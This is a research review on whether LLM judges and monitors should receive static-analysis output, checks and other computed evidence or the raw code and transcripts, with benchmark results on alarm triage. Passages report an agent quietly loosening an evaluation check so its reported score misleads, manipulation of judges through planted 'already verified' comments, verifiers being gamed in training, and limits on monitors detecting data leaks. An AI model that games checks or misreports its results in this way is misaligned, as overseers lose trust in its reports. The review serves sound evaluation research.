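# Should LLM judges receive precomputed symbolic evidence or the raw material?

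## What does it mean to give a judge evidence rather than raw material?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that gives a verdict or score on something others have produced, such as a piece of code, a factual claim or an AI agent's conduct. Its builder can give it the thing itself, which is the raw material, or can first run ordinary programs on the material and give the judge their findings, with or without the material. These findings are symbolic evidence because they are produced by explicit rules rather than a neural network's learned weights. They are precomputed if they are in the judge's prompt before it starts.

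A proposed code change makes the choice concrete. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, describe a real bug in an Android driver, and what follows is a simplified version of it. The driver copies numbers from a user's request into an array, `items`, which has sixteen slots numbered 0 to 15. Suppose a programmer notices that nothing limits the length of the request, and proposes to add the two lines that begin with a plus sign:

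```
+ if (request->count > 16)
+     return ERROR;
  int n = request->count;
  for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
      items[i] = request->value[i];
```

The fix looks right but misses some negative counts. A count of 40 now produces an error, and a count of 16 fills the array up to slot 15. However, `count` is a 64-bit number (declared in another file), while `n` has only 32 bits. A count of −4,294,967,279 passes the check because it is less than 16. The conversion then keeps only the lower 32 bits, which equal 17, and the loop writes past the end of the array.

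A judge reviewing this change might get the whole changed file, where the flaw is hard to spot because `count` is declared elsewhere, or only the lines above. It might get a line of output from an analysis program, which would be "index may exceed 15" if the program followed the conversion, or the false claim "n is at most 16" if it did not. It might get test results, which would all be passes because nobody thought to test a negative count. Or it might get all of these at once.

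### What judges do, and where

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines judging as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item to judge, C is the context that comes with it (instructions, a scoring guide, perhaps a model answer) and ŷ is the verdict. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds that a judge may grade one item, compare two or rank several, and may return an explanation and advice along with the result. Neither definition specifies what x and C must contain.

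LLM judges are already used in code review. Copilot code review, from the code-hosting company GitHub, comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. In a preview feature, its approval can satisfy a project's approval rule just as a colleague's would.

In fact-checking, the raw material has to include both the claim and the sources it was supposed to be consistent with. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and answered that the cost could not be determined from them, although one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge could detect this error only by reading the answer together with that passage.

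A monitor is a judge that reads what an AI agent did and reports problems. Its raw material is the transcript, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the complete record of an attempt, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a monitor should catch, in which an agent quietly replaces exact matching with a looser comparison of meaning, so the evaluation score it reports no longer measures what the user thinks it does.

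Judges also assign rewards in training. A verifier is a program or model that determines whether a model's answer earns reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so when a verifier accepts a bad answer, the model learns from that error.

### What counts as a check

A deterministic check is a program that always gives the same output for the same input. An LLM usually offers no such guarantee. According to Anthropic, code-based graders are fast, cheap and reproducible but can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form, while LLM graders can handle open-ended material but cost more, vary between runs and need calibration against human graders. Four kinds of deterministic check recur in the literature.

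Static analysis examines a program for defects without running it. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such tools apply predefined rules and produce many warnings, some of them false. *GitHub’s Copilot Code Review* (2025) explains that CodeQL, a widely used analyser, builds a graph of the code's structure and meaning and then runs queries on it. For the driver, a query might look for any path by which a user-supplied number reaches an array index.

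A diff lists the lines that differ between two versions of a text. The block of code above is a diff, with a few unchanged lines for context.

A string metric measures how much two pieces of text overlap. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) uses one to compare the words a system extracts from a contract with the words a human reviewer marked. The score is the number of distinct words that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either, and the extraction passes at 0.50 or above. Suppose the reviewer marked a clause of twelve different words and the system returned only the five that matter. The score is 5/12, about 0.42, so the extraction fails even though it is correct.

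A provenance check tests where something came from. The simplest one searches a source for the exact words that a report quotes from it. Another verifies the cryptographic signature on a file, which shows whether the holder of a particular key signed it and whether anyone has altered it since.

Precomputed evidence is the output of such programs, placed in the judge's prompt. It can be an alarm, which reports that something is wrong or missing ("index may exceed 15"), or an assurance, which reports that something is in order ("n is at most 16"). Some analysers supply both. Liu and Gao (2026) built one for C and C++ in *Trusting the Tool*. For each risky operation, it lists the safeguards that hold on every path leading to that operation and what the function fails to guarantee. Either kind of evidence can be false, even when the analyser is deterministic. An analyser that misses the conversion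 from 64 to 32 bits will miss it every time, and its false assurance will look the same as a correct one.

### Six designs

The designs differ in what the LLM reads and in what settles the verdict.

| Design | What the LLM reads | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material only | The material | The LLM |
| Evidence added | The material and the checks' output | The LLM |
| Evidence in place of raw material | The checks' output, or a record that a program built | The LLM |
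| Checks as a gate | Usually the material | Both: a failed check blocks approval |
| Judge that calls tools | The material, plus whatever it looks up or runs | The LLM |
| Model prepares, tool decides | The material and the question | The tool |

A judge given only raw material makes an end-to-end judgment. Copilot code review in its plain form comes close to this. According to GitHub's *Application card*, its prompt combines the code changes with context such as the pull request's title and description, and with any instructions the project has written. The distinction between raw material and evidence is slightly blurred here because the changes arrive as a diff, which is a program's output. But the diff consists of the programmer's own lines, copied without comment. The judge doesn't see the rest of the file.

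A judge can receive evidence alongside the raw material. Liu and Gao put a function and the analyser's notes about it into one prompt, so the model can compare each note with the code. Triage, which means deciding which of a tool's alarms are real, also gives the judge both. The judge assesses each alarm by testing it against the surrounding code. *Rise From The Ashes* (2026) cites LLift as an early example. LLift used an LLM to triage unresolved warnings about the Linux kernel.

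Evidence can also replace all or most of the material. Sun and colleagues do this for monitors. Their program, which makes no LLM calls, splits an agent's transcript into units, groups them as demand, action and response, and links related groups into a graph. The monitor reads views of that graph instead of the full context. The views still include the text of the units they select, and every unit has a pointer to its place in the original. A stricter version would show the monitor only labels and counts.

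A check used as a gate can reject work regardless of the judge's verdict. Wahi runs mechanical checks on a proposed edit before an LLM grades it, and applies the edit only if both accept. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, uses the same rule and passes an agent's process only if both the rule check and the LLM judge pass it. A gate can also come after the judge. For example, a GitHub project can block a change with unresolved CodeQL findings from being merged, regardless of what reviewers thought of it.

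A weighted average also combines a check with a judge, but unlike a gate, it lets a high score from the judge offset a failed check. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that operate phones, computes some of its scores as λ × (rule score) + (1 − λ) × (LLM score). With λ at 0.4, a failed check and a perfect LLM score still yield 0.6. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, recommends mandatory gates for properties such as factual correctness because a good total can hide a failure that should be decisive.

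A judge that calls tools starts with the material and gathers evidence from it. In the scheme of You and colleagues, the judge takes an action such as opening a file or running a test, adds the result to its evidence, and repeats until it gives a verdict. The builder may fix the sequence of actions beforehand or let the judge choose each action based on the last result. In a survey of judges that evaluate software, He and colleagues call for more designs of this general kind. When reviewing the driver, such a judge could open the file that declares `count` and find that its type is 64-bit.

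The last design reverses the roles, so the LLM does only the preparatory work and a tool judges whether the bug is real. Li and colleagues have a model write a harness, a small program that sets up just enough of the driver for an analyser to examine one warning. The analyser, Frama-C/Eva, computes which values each variable could take. The system dismisses the warning only if the harness passes a set of validity checks and the analyser rules out the error. The LLM's assumptions can still affect the result, because the analyser examines the harness rather than the driver itself.

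All but the first can be hybrid pipelines, in which deterministic checks and an LLM both contribute to the verdict, and one product may contain several of them. In October 2025, GitHub's *New public preview features in Copilot code review* (2025) announced a reviewer that calls tools to gather context from the whole project, together with findings from CodeQL and from ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript against style and error rules. If the project also has a merge rule, the same pull request is subject to a tool-calling judge, a set of deterministic findings and a gate.

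### Two ways to be wrong

A missed problem is a bad item that passes as good. A false alarm is a good item that a tool or the judge flags or rejects. The more common terms, "false positive" and "false negative", are ambiguous here. A security researcher who counts a detected bug as a positive will call a missed bug a false negative. Someone training a model, who counts a passing answer as a positive, will call the same kind of error a false positive.

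Overall accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, adds the two errors together. Take 1,000 proposed changes, of which 50 contain a serious fault, and three invented judges:

| Judge | Faults caught | Missed problems | Good changes passed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 50 | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Lenient | 10 | 40 | 940 | 10 | 95% |
| Strict | 40 | 10 | 910 | 40 | 95% |

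All three judges have the same accuracy, although the first approves everything without reading the code. Their recall, the share of real faults that a judge finds, is 0%, 20% and 80%. Precision, the share of a judge's complaints that are justified, is 50% for both the lenient judge and the strict one. Kumar and colleagues often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items left alone. It is 0.50, the level of chance, for the judge that approves everything, and about 0.59 and 0.88 for the other two.

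Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, which is itself a choice. The strict judge's users spend some afternoons reading thirty extra false alarms. Whether catching thirty more faults justifies that time depends on what the faults would do, so the answer may differ between a phone driver and a holiday photo app.

For some designs, we can predict without an experiment which way the balance between missed problems and false alarms will shift. Compared with the same judge alone, a gate that requires both the check and the judge to accept can only reduce missed problems and increase false alarms. Triage does the reverse, because an LLM that discards some of an analyser's alarms can only reduce the false ones and may also discard real ones.

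### Four grounds for comparison

The most obvious standard for comparing these designs is accuracy, with the two errors counted separately where the data allow. It is also the standard researchers measure most. Three other standards matter as much to anyone who has to rely on the verdicts.

The choice affects how a judge handles new kinds of cases. A rule that checks array bounds will not flag a change that applies a customer's discount twice. A judge that sees the code might notice the error, but one that sees only the rule's output cannot, and it may take an empty report to mean that the code has no problems.

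Another consideration is resistance to manipulation. The person whose work is under review often writes part of what the judge reads, and can add a comment stating that a static analyser has already verified the bounds. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) treats attacks on judges as a field of study. Judges can also come under pressure without an attacker, because a model in training will drift towards whatever its verifier rewards.

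The last is checkability, or how well someone who does not trust the judge can confirm the verdict. A sceptic can only read and weigh an LLM's explanation. For a dismissed warning, the pipeline of Li and colleagues provides the harness, the outcome of each validity check and the analyser's result, so a sceptic can run the analysis again.

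## What can a computed check tell a judge that it could not read for itself?

In one sense, a computed check tells a judge nothing it could not read for itself. If a program works only from the code, everything in its output was already in the code, and a reader with unlimited time and skill could have worked it out. The data-processing inequality in information theory is the precise form of this claim.

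Let Y be the truth about an item (say, whether a change is defective), X the raw material, and E = f(X) the output of a deterministic check f. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The inequality is:

I(E;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

A judge that gets both the material and the evidence has I(X,E;Y) = I(X;Y), exactly what it had without the evidence, because anyone who knows X can calculate E. A judge that gets only the evidence has

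I(E;Y) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|E)

The last term is the information about the truth that someone could still get from the material after seeing the check's output. It is zero only if the check captures everything in the material that is relevant to the verdict. A bounds checker run on the driver shows whether an index can exceed 15, but not whether the driver puts the right values in the right slots.

So an ideal judge should always get the raw material, and evidence computed from it is at best harmless. This argument assumes that the judge can work out anything the material implies and that the check used only that material. Either assumption can be false, and computed evidence can help in a different way in each case.

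### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures information for a reader with limited computing power instead of an ideal reader. It gives the example of intercepted messages in code. By the standard measure, an encrypted message carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, since enough computation would recover the plain text, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns nothing about the plans from it.

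Their definition starts from a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. Each method f takes the material x and returns a probability f[x](y) for each possible answer y. The uncertainty left after reading is what remains under the best available method:

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

Usable information is the reduction from the uncertainty the reader had without the material:

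I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Suppose half of all changes are defective, so the judge starts with one bit of uncertainty about each change. If the judge is 80% sure of each verdict after its best reading of the code, and is right 80% of the time, the code holds about 0.28 bits of usable information for it. If the same judge would be 95% sure after seeing a check's output, and right 95% of the time, the output holds about 0.71 bits, even though the check used only the code.

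Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable. The inequality still holds for mutual information but not for usable information, which is a different quantity.

This definition assumes the best method in V, but an LLM judge with a particular prompt is just one method. The definition also requires V to include the option of ignoring the input, which guarantees that extra input never hurts. LLMs may lack that option. In a pilot study, Liu and Gao gave a model an analyser's notes on functions it was auditing. Several times the model reached the correct conclusion by itself, then abandoned it because a note contradicted it. Evidence can therefore contain plenty of usable information and still make the verdicts worse.

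### How much analysis can a model do by reading?

How much a computed result helps a judge depends on whether the judge would have worked it out anyway. Some computations that are trivial for a program are hard for a model. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. A diff would list them at once. On pull requests, the best model had an F1 score of 40%, a measure that is high only if precision and recall are both high. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, the three models they tested scored at least 86%. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. The researchers suspect that the attention mechanism, which relates each piece of text to other pieces, is the cause, because a missing line leaves nothing to attend to.

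Those models are old, but the weakness has persisted in some newer judges. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight judge designs on clinical notes written from transcripts of consultations. They measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below the same note without the flaw, so guessing gives 0.5. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Judges detected omissions better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. An LLM did both steps, so breaking a task into steps can make it easier even without a deterministic program.

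For code, the value of a computed check depends heavily on scale. Liu and Gao's pilot also had a model predict the output of short Python programs step by step. They extracted and checked 1,257 factual claims from its reasoning. None of the 337 claims about the programs' structure was wrong, so a static analyser would have had nothing to correct. The few errors concerned values in a particular run, such as how often a loop repeated.

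Tracing which functions call which is harder. *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (Su and McMillan, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini on this task with Java code and compared their answers with a tool's. The overlap (shared items divided by all items) was between 0.11 and 0.19, and at most 0.07 when the task was to trace how values pass through a function. The study did not include reasoning models. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with newer models on real programs that averaged roughly 40 to 60 lines. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an F1 of 72.9%. One of its recurring errors was listing calls in branches that never ran.

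Models do much worse on whole projects. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 480 questions about what happens when particular tests run in 12 Python projects. The models could browse the files but not run them. A typical question involved about 600 function calls and nearly 4,000 executed lines. GPT-5.4, the best model, answered 37.7% correctly. For single tests, it scored 69.6% on questions about the path through one function, 25.6% on calls between functions and 6.8% on the flow of values. In one case, it listed 260 links between places where a variable is set and places where it is used, when only 44 had occurred. Only exact answers counted as correct, but the researchers examined 299 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers and found that 93% were substantially wrong.

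Newer models with better tools do better, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. *ICALL-BENCH* (2026) gives agents static-analysis tools and tests them on calls between functions in compiled programs. Claude Opus 5 passed 81% of the cases and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 72%, but a pass means only that the answer contained no error the benchmark could verify. Another approach is to make the model read more methodically. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) has agents decide, without running the code, whether two patches would produce the same test results. The agent must fill in a certificate with its premises, a trace for each test and a conclusion.

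These tests all measure tracing, and a judge can often reach a verdict with less of it. A reviewer of the driver only needs to notice the place where a 64-bit number becomes a 32-bit one, not list every link between variables. Still, the results suggest that computed evidence is most useful when it follows a value through many files, because a strong model would often make mistakes doing that itself. Restating what a short function does would tell such a model little.

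### Checks that see more than the judge

A check can also draw on something the judge doesn't have. Call it Z, so that the evidence is now g(X,Z). The information available to a judge with both the material and the evidence becomes:

I(X,E;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(E;Y|X)

The second term was zero when the check used only X. It can be positive when the check also uses Z, and a more capable judge can't make up for lacking Z. Z might be the behaviour of the code when it runs, the state of a system after an agent has finished, a build setting that disables the branch of the Linux kernel under review, or tests that a coding agent has not seen. Verifying a signature helps in both ways, because it uses a key that the judge may not have and arithmetic that no one does by reading.

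*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with a hard-coded verifier on 120 completed attempts by agents at tasks in desktop applications, such as editing a spreadsheet. People also assessed the attempts. The judge and the verifier used the same checklist for each task but different evidence. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to matter, and looked at screenshots of those steps, with the option to ask for more. The verifier queried the application itself, for example by parsing the saved file or reading a settings database.

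The verifier matched the human verdict on 113 of the 120 tasks and the judge on 95. On individual checklist items, the verifier agreed with humans 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. The gap is wider for whole tasks because a task has about seven items on average and one wrong item can change its verdict. Many of the judge's errors came from details that are tiny on a screen. For example, an agent might type two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells, a mistake that is easy to miss in a screenshot but clear in the file.

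The comparison somewhat overstates the verifiers' advantage. Before a round of repairs, they agreed with people only 85.2% of the time on these 120 tasks, against 79% for the judge. Wei and colleagues looked for faults by comparing the verifiers with an LLM evaluator on 450 other tasks. They traced 76 disagreements to errors in the checks, and an automatic procedure fixed 68 of them. They also excluded 17 tasks with a requirement that code could not reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram joins two boxes. And the comparison doesn't show how the judge would have done with the application's state in its prompt. It supports only the conclusion that a debugged program that can read the outcome directly does better than a judge inferring it from screenshots.

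### Violations that leave no trace in one transcript

Even a complete record of what an agent did is sometimes not enough for a judge to spot a failure. Suppose several companies share one AI agent, and a user at one of them asks for the delivery address on file. If the agent replies with the address of another company's customer, that is a serious leak, but the transcript may look the same as if the address were correct.

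Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit for any monitor that reads a single transcript. Let P₀ be the distribution of transcripts from clean runs and P₁ the distribution from runs with a leak. Then:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of transcripts. To prove this, let A be the set of transcripts that the monitor approves. The monitor's balanced accuracy is ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)], and the difference in brackets cannot exceed TV. When TV is 0, clean and leaking runs produce the same transcripts equally often, so every monitor performs at chance. A perfect monitor is possible when TV is 1, because clean and leaking runs then have no transcripts in common.

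Xu built 40 artificial cases with a TV of exactly 0. Each had a pool of four interchangeable values, and chance alone decided which value was the user's own and which was someone else's. Nine models acted as monitors, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Some received a second run of the same request, made after a change to the other company's data. If the answer changes too, it must have come from that data. Some also received an explicit rule telling them to compare the values. The figures are average balanced accuracy:

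| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (told to imagine a second run) |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One transcript and the true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

The experiment separates the two ways evidence can help: the second run adds information that the transcript lacks, and the rule provides a procedure that the models often failed to apply unprompted. Asking the models to imagine the second run added no information, and their imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time.

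In other cases, where TV was 1, the leak was visible, as when the assistant gave a blood group as a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the requested field scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. Today's models may well notice a blood group in an address field without help, but they would still be at chance in the cases where TV is 0.

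A second run is only a partial remedy, because someone has to decide what to compare. When the monitors compared only the requested value, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic, because an assistant rarely words a reply the same way twice.

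A simple statistical test also exposed a flaw that two leading LLM judges had missed in an earlier, handwritten version of Xu's own benchmark. The judges had approved all 40 cases, agreeing that nobody could detect the leak from one transcript. The test showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the case.

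### When agreement counts as evidence

Once a judge has seen a check's output, the judge's verdict may no longer be independent of the check's result. Suppose 2% of changes are defective, and a check flags 90% of the defective ones and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it flags 18 of the 20 defective ones and 49 of the 980 sound ones, so a flagged change has a 27% chance (18/67) of being defective.

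An LLM judge now reviews a flagged change and reports a defect. Suppose the judge reports defects five times as often in defective changes as in sound ones, and that its reading is independent of the check, so the flag makes it no more likely to report a defect in either group. Its report then multiplies the odds of a defect by five, so 18 to 49 becomes 90 to 49, a probability of 65%.

If the judge just repeats the tool's verdict, it reports a defect in all 67 flagged changes. Its report is then equally likely whether a change is defective or sound, so the probability that a flagged change is defective stays at 27%. But a person reading the results sees only that the judge agrees with the flag, and could mistake this for a second flag from an equally good, independent check. They would then count the same evidence twice and arrive at 87%.

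Most judges probably fall somewhere in between. On its own, a judge might report a defect in 50% of defective changes and 10% of sound ones, the same ratio of five to one. With the flag in its prompt, the figures rise to 90% and 60%. The judge now catches more defects, but its agreement is much weaker evidence, because the ratio has dropped to 1.5 to one. A flagged change that the judge also reports as defective has a 36% chance of being so. A builder could keep the judge's reading independent by asking for it before showing the flag, but then the flag can't help the judge find where to look.

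Even separate readings can share a mistake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that three agents relying on the same upstream tool may supply much less independent information than three independent messages would. It also found in experiments that models adopt an outside error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible. In the driver, the false assurance "n is at most 16" matches what a quick reading of the two added lines suggests. A judge that skims the fix and an analyser that ignores the conversion to 32 bits would agree, and both would be wrong for the same reason.

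## Do static-analysis results make an LLM's verdicts on code more accurate?

Most research on this question is about triage, in which an LLM judges whether an analyser's alarms are real. LLMs can do this well if they get the right code. But triage studies cannot show whether the analyser's output makes a model better at finding defects, because the alarms are what the model has to judge. Only a few researchers have had a model look for problems in the same code with and without the analyser's findings.

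### How an analyser raises an alarm

Many analysers search for a path from a source, where a potential problem enters the program, to a sink, where it would do harm. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, give an example from the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of small Java programs for testing security tools. This is a shortened version:

```
String param = request.getHeader("name");
map.put("keyA", "a_Value");
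map.put("keyB", param);
String bar = map.get("keyA");
Runtime.getRuntime().exec("echo " + bar);
```

The source is the first line, which reads text that a user controls. The sink is the last line, which runs a command on the server. An attacker could run their own commands if the user's text reached the sink, but it doesn't, because the program stores the text in a map under `keyB` and then fetches the harmless value under `keyA`. CodeQL raises an alarm anyway because it detects that the user's text enters the map and that something from the map reaches the command, but it doesn't track the keys.

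Analysers are designed to take such shortcuts. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches has over a billion possible paths, and a tool that scans millions of lines of code can't examine every path. If it can't rule a path out, it treats the path as possible. This makes it less likely to miss a real bug but produces many false alarms. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that over 90% of the alarms from an internal analyser at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, were false. Reviewers there spend about ten minutes on each alarm, and a second reviewer rechecks every alarm that the first one dismisses.

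False alarms can also be reduced without an LLM. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java* (2026), researchers refined the CodeQL queries, which removed 409 of the 500 false alarms they had reviewed and kept seven of eight real alarms. Eight is too few to estimate how often such changes would hide a vulnerability.

### From alarm to verdict

A triage pipeline starts with the alarm, which identifies a rule and a line of code. It then adds a data-flow trace, the ordered list of steps by which a value travels from source to sink. In the example above, the text passes from the header to `param` and into the map, and the analyser reports that it continues through `bar` to the command. The pipeline also adds a code slice, the lines and functions that the trace passes through, which may be in several files. Some pipelines also extract path conditions, which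 state what must be true at each branch for execution to get from the source to the sink. The LLM receives some or all of this and decides whether the alarm is real.

LLM4PFA, which Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) present in *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis*, concentrates on the path conditions. One of its examples is a CodeQL alarm about the Linux kernel, which warns that a pointer called `tun_info` might be null (point to nothing) when the program uses it. Two facts about the code rule this out:

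- `connected` and `md` are both true only if `tun_info` is not null.
- The program reaches the line that uses `tun_info` only if `connected` and `md` are both true.

So no run can reach that line with a null pointer. The two facts are hard to connect because more than 60 lines, with many other conditions, separate them.

LLM4PFA looks for such contradictions one function at a time. A program first extracts the conditions that must hold for execution to reach the sink and those that would make the function exit early. LLM agents then work out which values each variable could have, fetching the bodies of called functions if needed. An LLM translates the results into formulas for Z3, a constraint solver, which checks whether any set of values satisfies them all. If none does, the pipeline dismisses the alarm.

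The solver's logic is sound, but an LLM wrote its premises. Suppose an analyser correctly warns that the index `i` in the Android driver can exceed 15, and the LLM writes these conditions:

count ≤ 16,  n = count,  i < n,  i > 15

No whole numbers satisfy all four conditions, so the pipeline would dismiss the alarm and miss a real bug. The mistake is in the second condition, which leaves out the conversion from 64 to 32 bits. The LLM would have to detect that conversion and write it into the formula. The sample formulas in LLM4PFA's prompt would not help with this, because they use Z3's ordinary integers, which never overflow.

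Li and colleagues point out that a single failing run is enough to confirm an alarm, whereas dismissing one means claiming that no run can trigger the error. Their pipeline, in which the analyser's result is final, removed 49–64% of 160 false alarms and missed no confirmed bug.

Du, Yu and colleagues tested LLM4PFA with GPT-4o mini on 364 alarms about the Linux kernel and two other large C projects. Only 45 of the alarms were real, and LLM4PFA kept 42 of them. They compared it with LLM4SA, an earlier system that puts the alarm and the code along the chain of function calls into one prompt and asks for a verdict.

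| Type of alarm | False alarms removed by LLM4SA | By LLM4PFA |
|---|---|---|
| Null pointer | 51% | 72% |
| Buffer overflow | 26% | 86% |
| Use of memory after its release | 92% | 96% |

The extra machinery made little difference for the last type, where a simple check in the code was usually enough to reach a verdict. For the other types, much of its benefit came from letting the agents look up called functions. In a test without this ability, the share of false alarms removed fell from 71% to 26%.

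### The Tencent alarms

In the Tencent study, Du, Feng and colleagues tested both systems on the company's advertising software. The code is private, so it is unlikely to be in any model's training data, which makes it a better test than well-known open-source projects. The researchers collected 433 alarms from September 2024 to June 2025 that had complete records. Tencent's reviewers had found 328 of them false and 105 real.

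Four models judged each alarm three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers compared a basic prompt with three that added an instruction to reason step by step, examples of real and false alarms, or a description of the bug type. They also ran the two hybrid systems. Each cell below gives the percentage of real bugs kept (the recall), then the percentage of false alarms removed.

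| Method | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3-Coder | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 66 / 45 | 83 / 26 | 62 / 52 | 84 / 29 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 76 / 40 | 94 / 25 | 79 / 38 | 90 / 24 |
| Examples | 64 / 43 | 74 / 72 | 59 / 72 | 83 / 65 |
| Bug-type description | 54 / 52 | 87 / 60 | 64 / 65 | 83 / 57 |
| LLM4SA | 84 / 84 | 72 / 89 | 65 / 96 | 86 / 92 |
| LLM4PFA | 75 / 98 | 88 / 94 | 79 / 98 | 86 / 95 |

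With the basic prompt, the models' balanced accuracy in telling real alarms from false ones was only about 0.55 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.50. Asking for step-by-step reasoning mostly made them accept more of the analyser's alarms, so they kept more real bugs but removed fewer false alarms. Examples helped three of the four models considerably but did not help GPT-4o. LLM4PFA raised balanced accuracy to between 0.87 and 0.91.

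LLM4PFA removed 94–98% of the false alarms, but of the two models that reached 98%, one also discarded a quarter of the real bugs and the other a fifth. Claude Opus 4 had the best balance. It would remove about 308 of the 328 false alarms and lose about 13 of the 105 real bugs. Its recall is still below the 90% that the company expects, so the researchers suggest replacing only one of the two rounds of human review.

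Cost is hardly an obstacle. Across the methods priced, checking an alarm took 2.1 to 109.5 seconds and cost $0.0011 to $0.12. LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 was the most expensive, and at that rate all 433 alarms would cost about $52. People would need about 127 hours to review the same alarms, at ten minutes per review and with a second review for each false alarm.

Most methods did best on alarms about division by zero, which follow a few simple patterns, and worst on null pointers, where the answer often depends on a complicated set of conditions. The alarms that every method got wrong were in functions 96 lines longer than average, with 21 more conditional statements. The overall results were good partly because the alarms were easy. Tencent's analyser considers little context, so most of its warnings concern short fragments of code. LLM4PFA scored lower on null-pointer alarms in the open-source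 projects, which suggests that methods do worse on harder alarms, although it ran there with a weaker model.

### ZeroFalse

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroFalse*, give the model more of the analyser's output and leave the verdict to the model. Their prompt includes:

- the CodeQL alarm, with its rule and message
- the trace, with CodeQL's note on each step
- the code between the steps, including the signatures of the functions involved
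- 10 to 20 rules about the type of vulnerability, such as which operations people often mistake for safeguards
- a short checklist for reaching a verdict

The researchers tested ten models on two sets of CodeQL alarms. On 1,974 cases from the OWASP Benchmark, Grok 4 did best, with an F1 of 0.912. On OpenVuln, a set of 58 alarms from seven open-source projects, GPT-5 did best, with an F1 of 0.955. These scores measure how well a model identifies false alarms, so "recall" here means the share of false alarms removed, whereas in the Tencent study it means the share of real bugs kept.

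GPT-5 removed 32 of OpenVuln's 35 false alarms and kept all 23 real vulnerabilities. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, looks nearly as good, with an F1 of 0.904 and 33 false alarms removed, but its precision implies that it also dismissed five of the 23 real vulnerabilities. The set is also less varied than its size suggests, because two projects with no real vulnerabilities supplied 29 of the 35 false alarms.

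Iranmanesh and colleagues also ran a reduced prompt with only the rule, the alarm message and nearby code. The nearby code was the whole file for OWASP, because its files are short, and five lines on either side of each step in the trace for OpenVuln.

| Model | OWASP, reduced prompt | OWASP, full prompt | OpenVuln, reduced prompt | OpenVuln, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.758 | 0.811 | 0.621 | 0.955 |
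| Grok 4 | 0.830 | 0.912 | 0.655 | 0.923 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.523 | 0.904 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.895 | 0.791 | 0.458 | 0.654 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.892 | 0.910 | 0.615 | 0.372 |

Across all ten models, the full prompt raised F1 by an average of 0.04 on OWASP and 0.18 on OpenVuln. The larger gain on OpenVuln would be expected if a computed trace helps most when the model can't see the whole path. But the comparison can't confirm this, because the full prompt added the trace, the rules and the checklist together, and on OpenVuln it also selected the code differently. For Mixtral, which has a small context window, part of the gain may have come from having fewer prompts that were too long to process.

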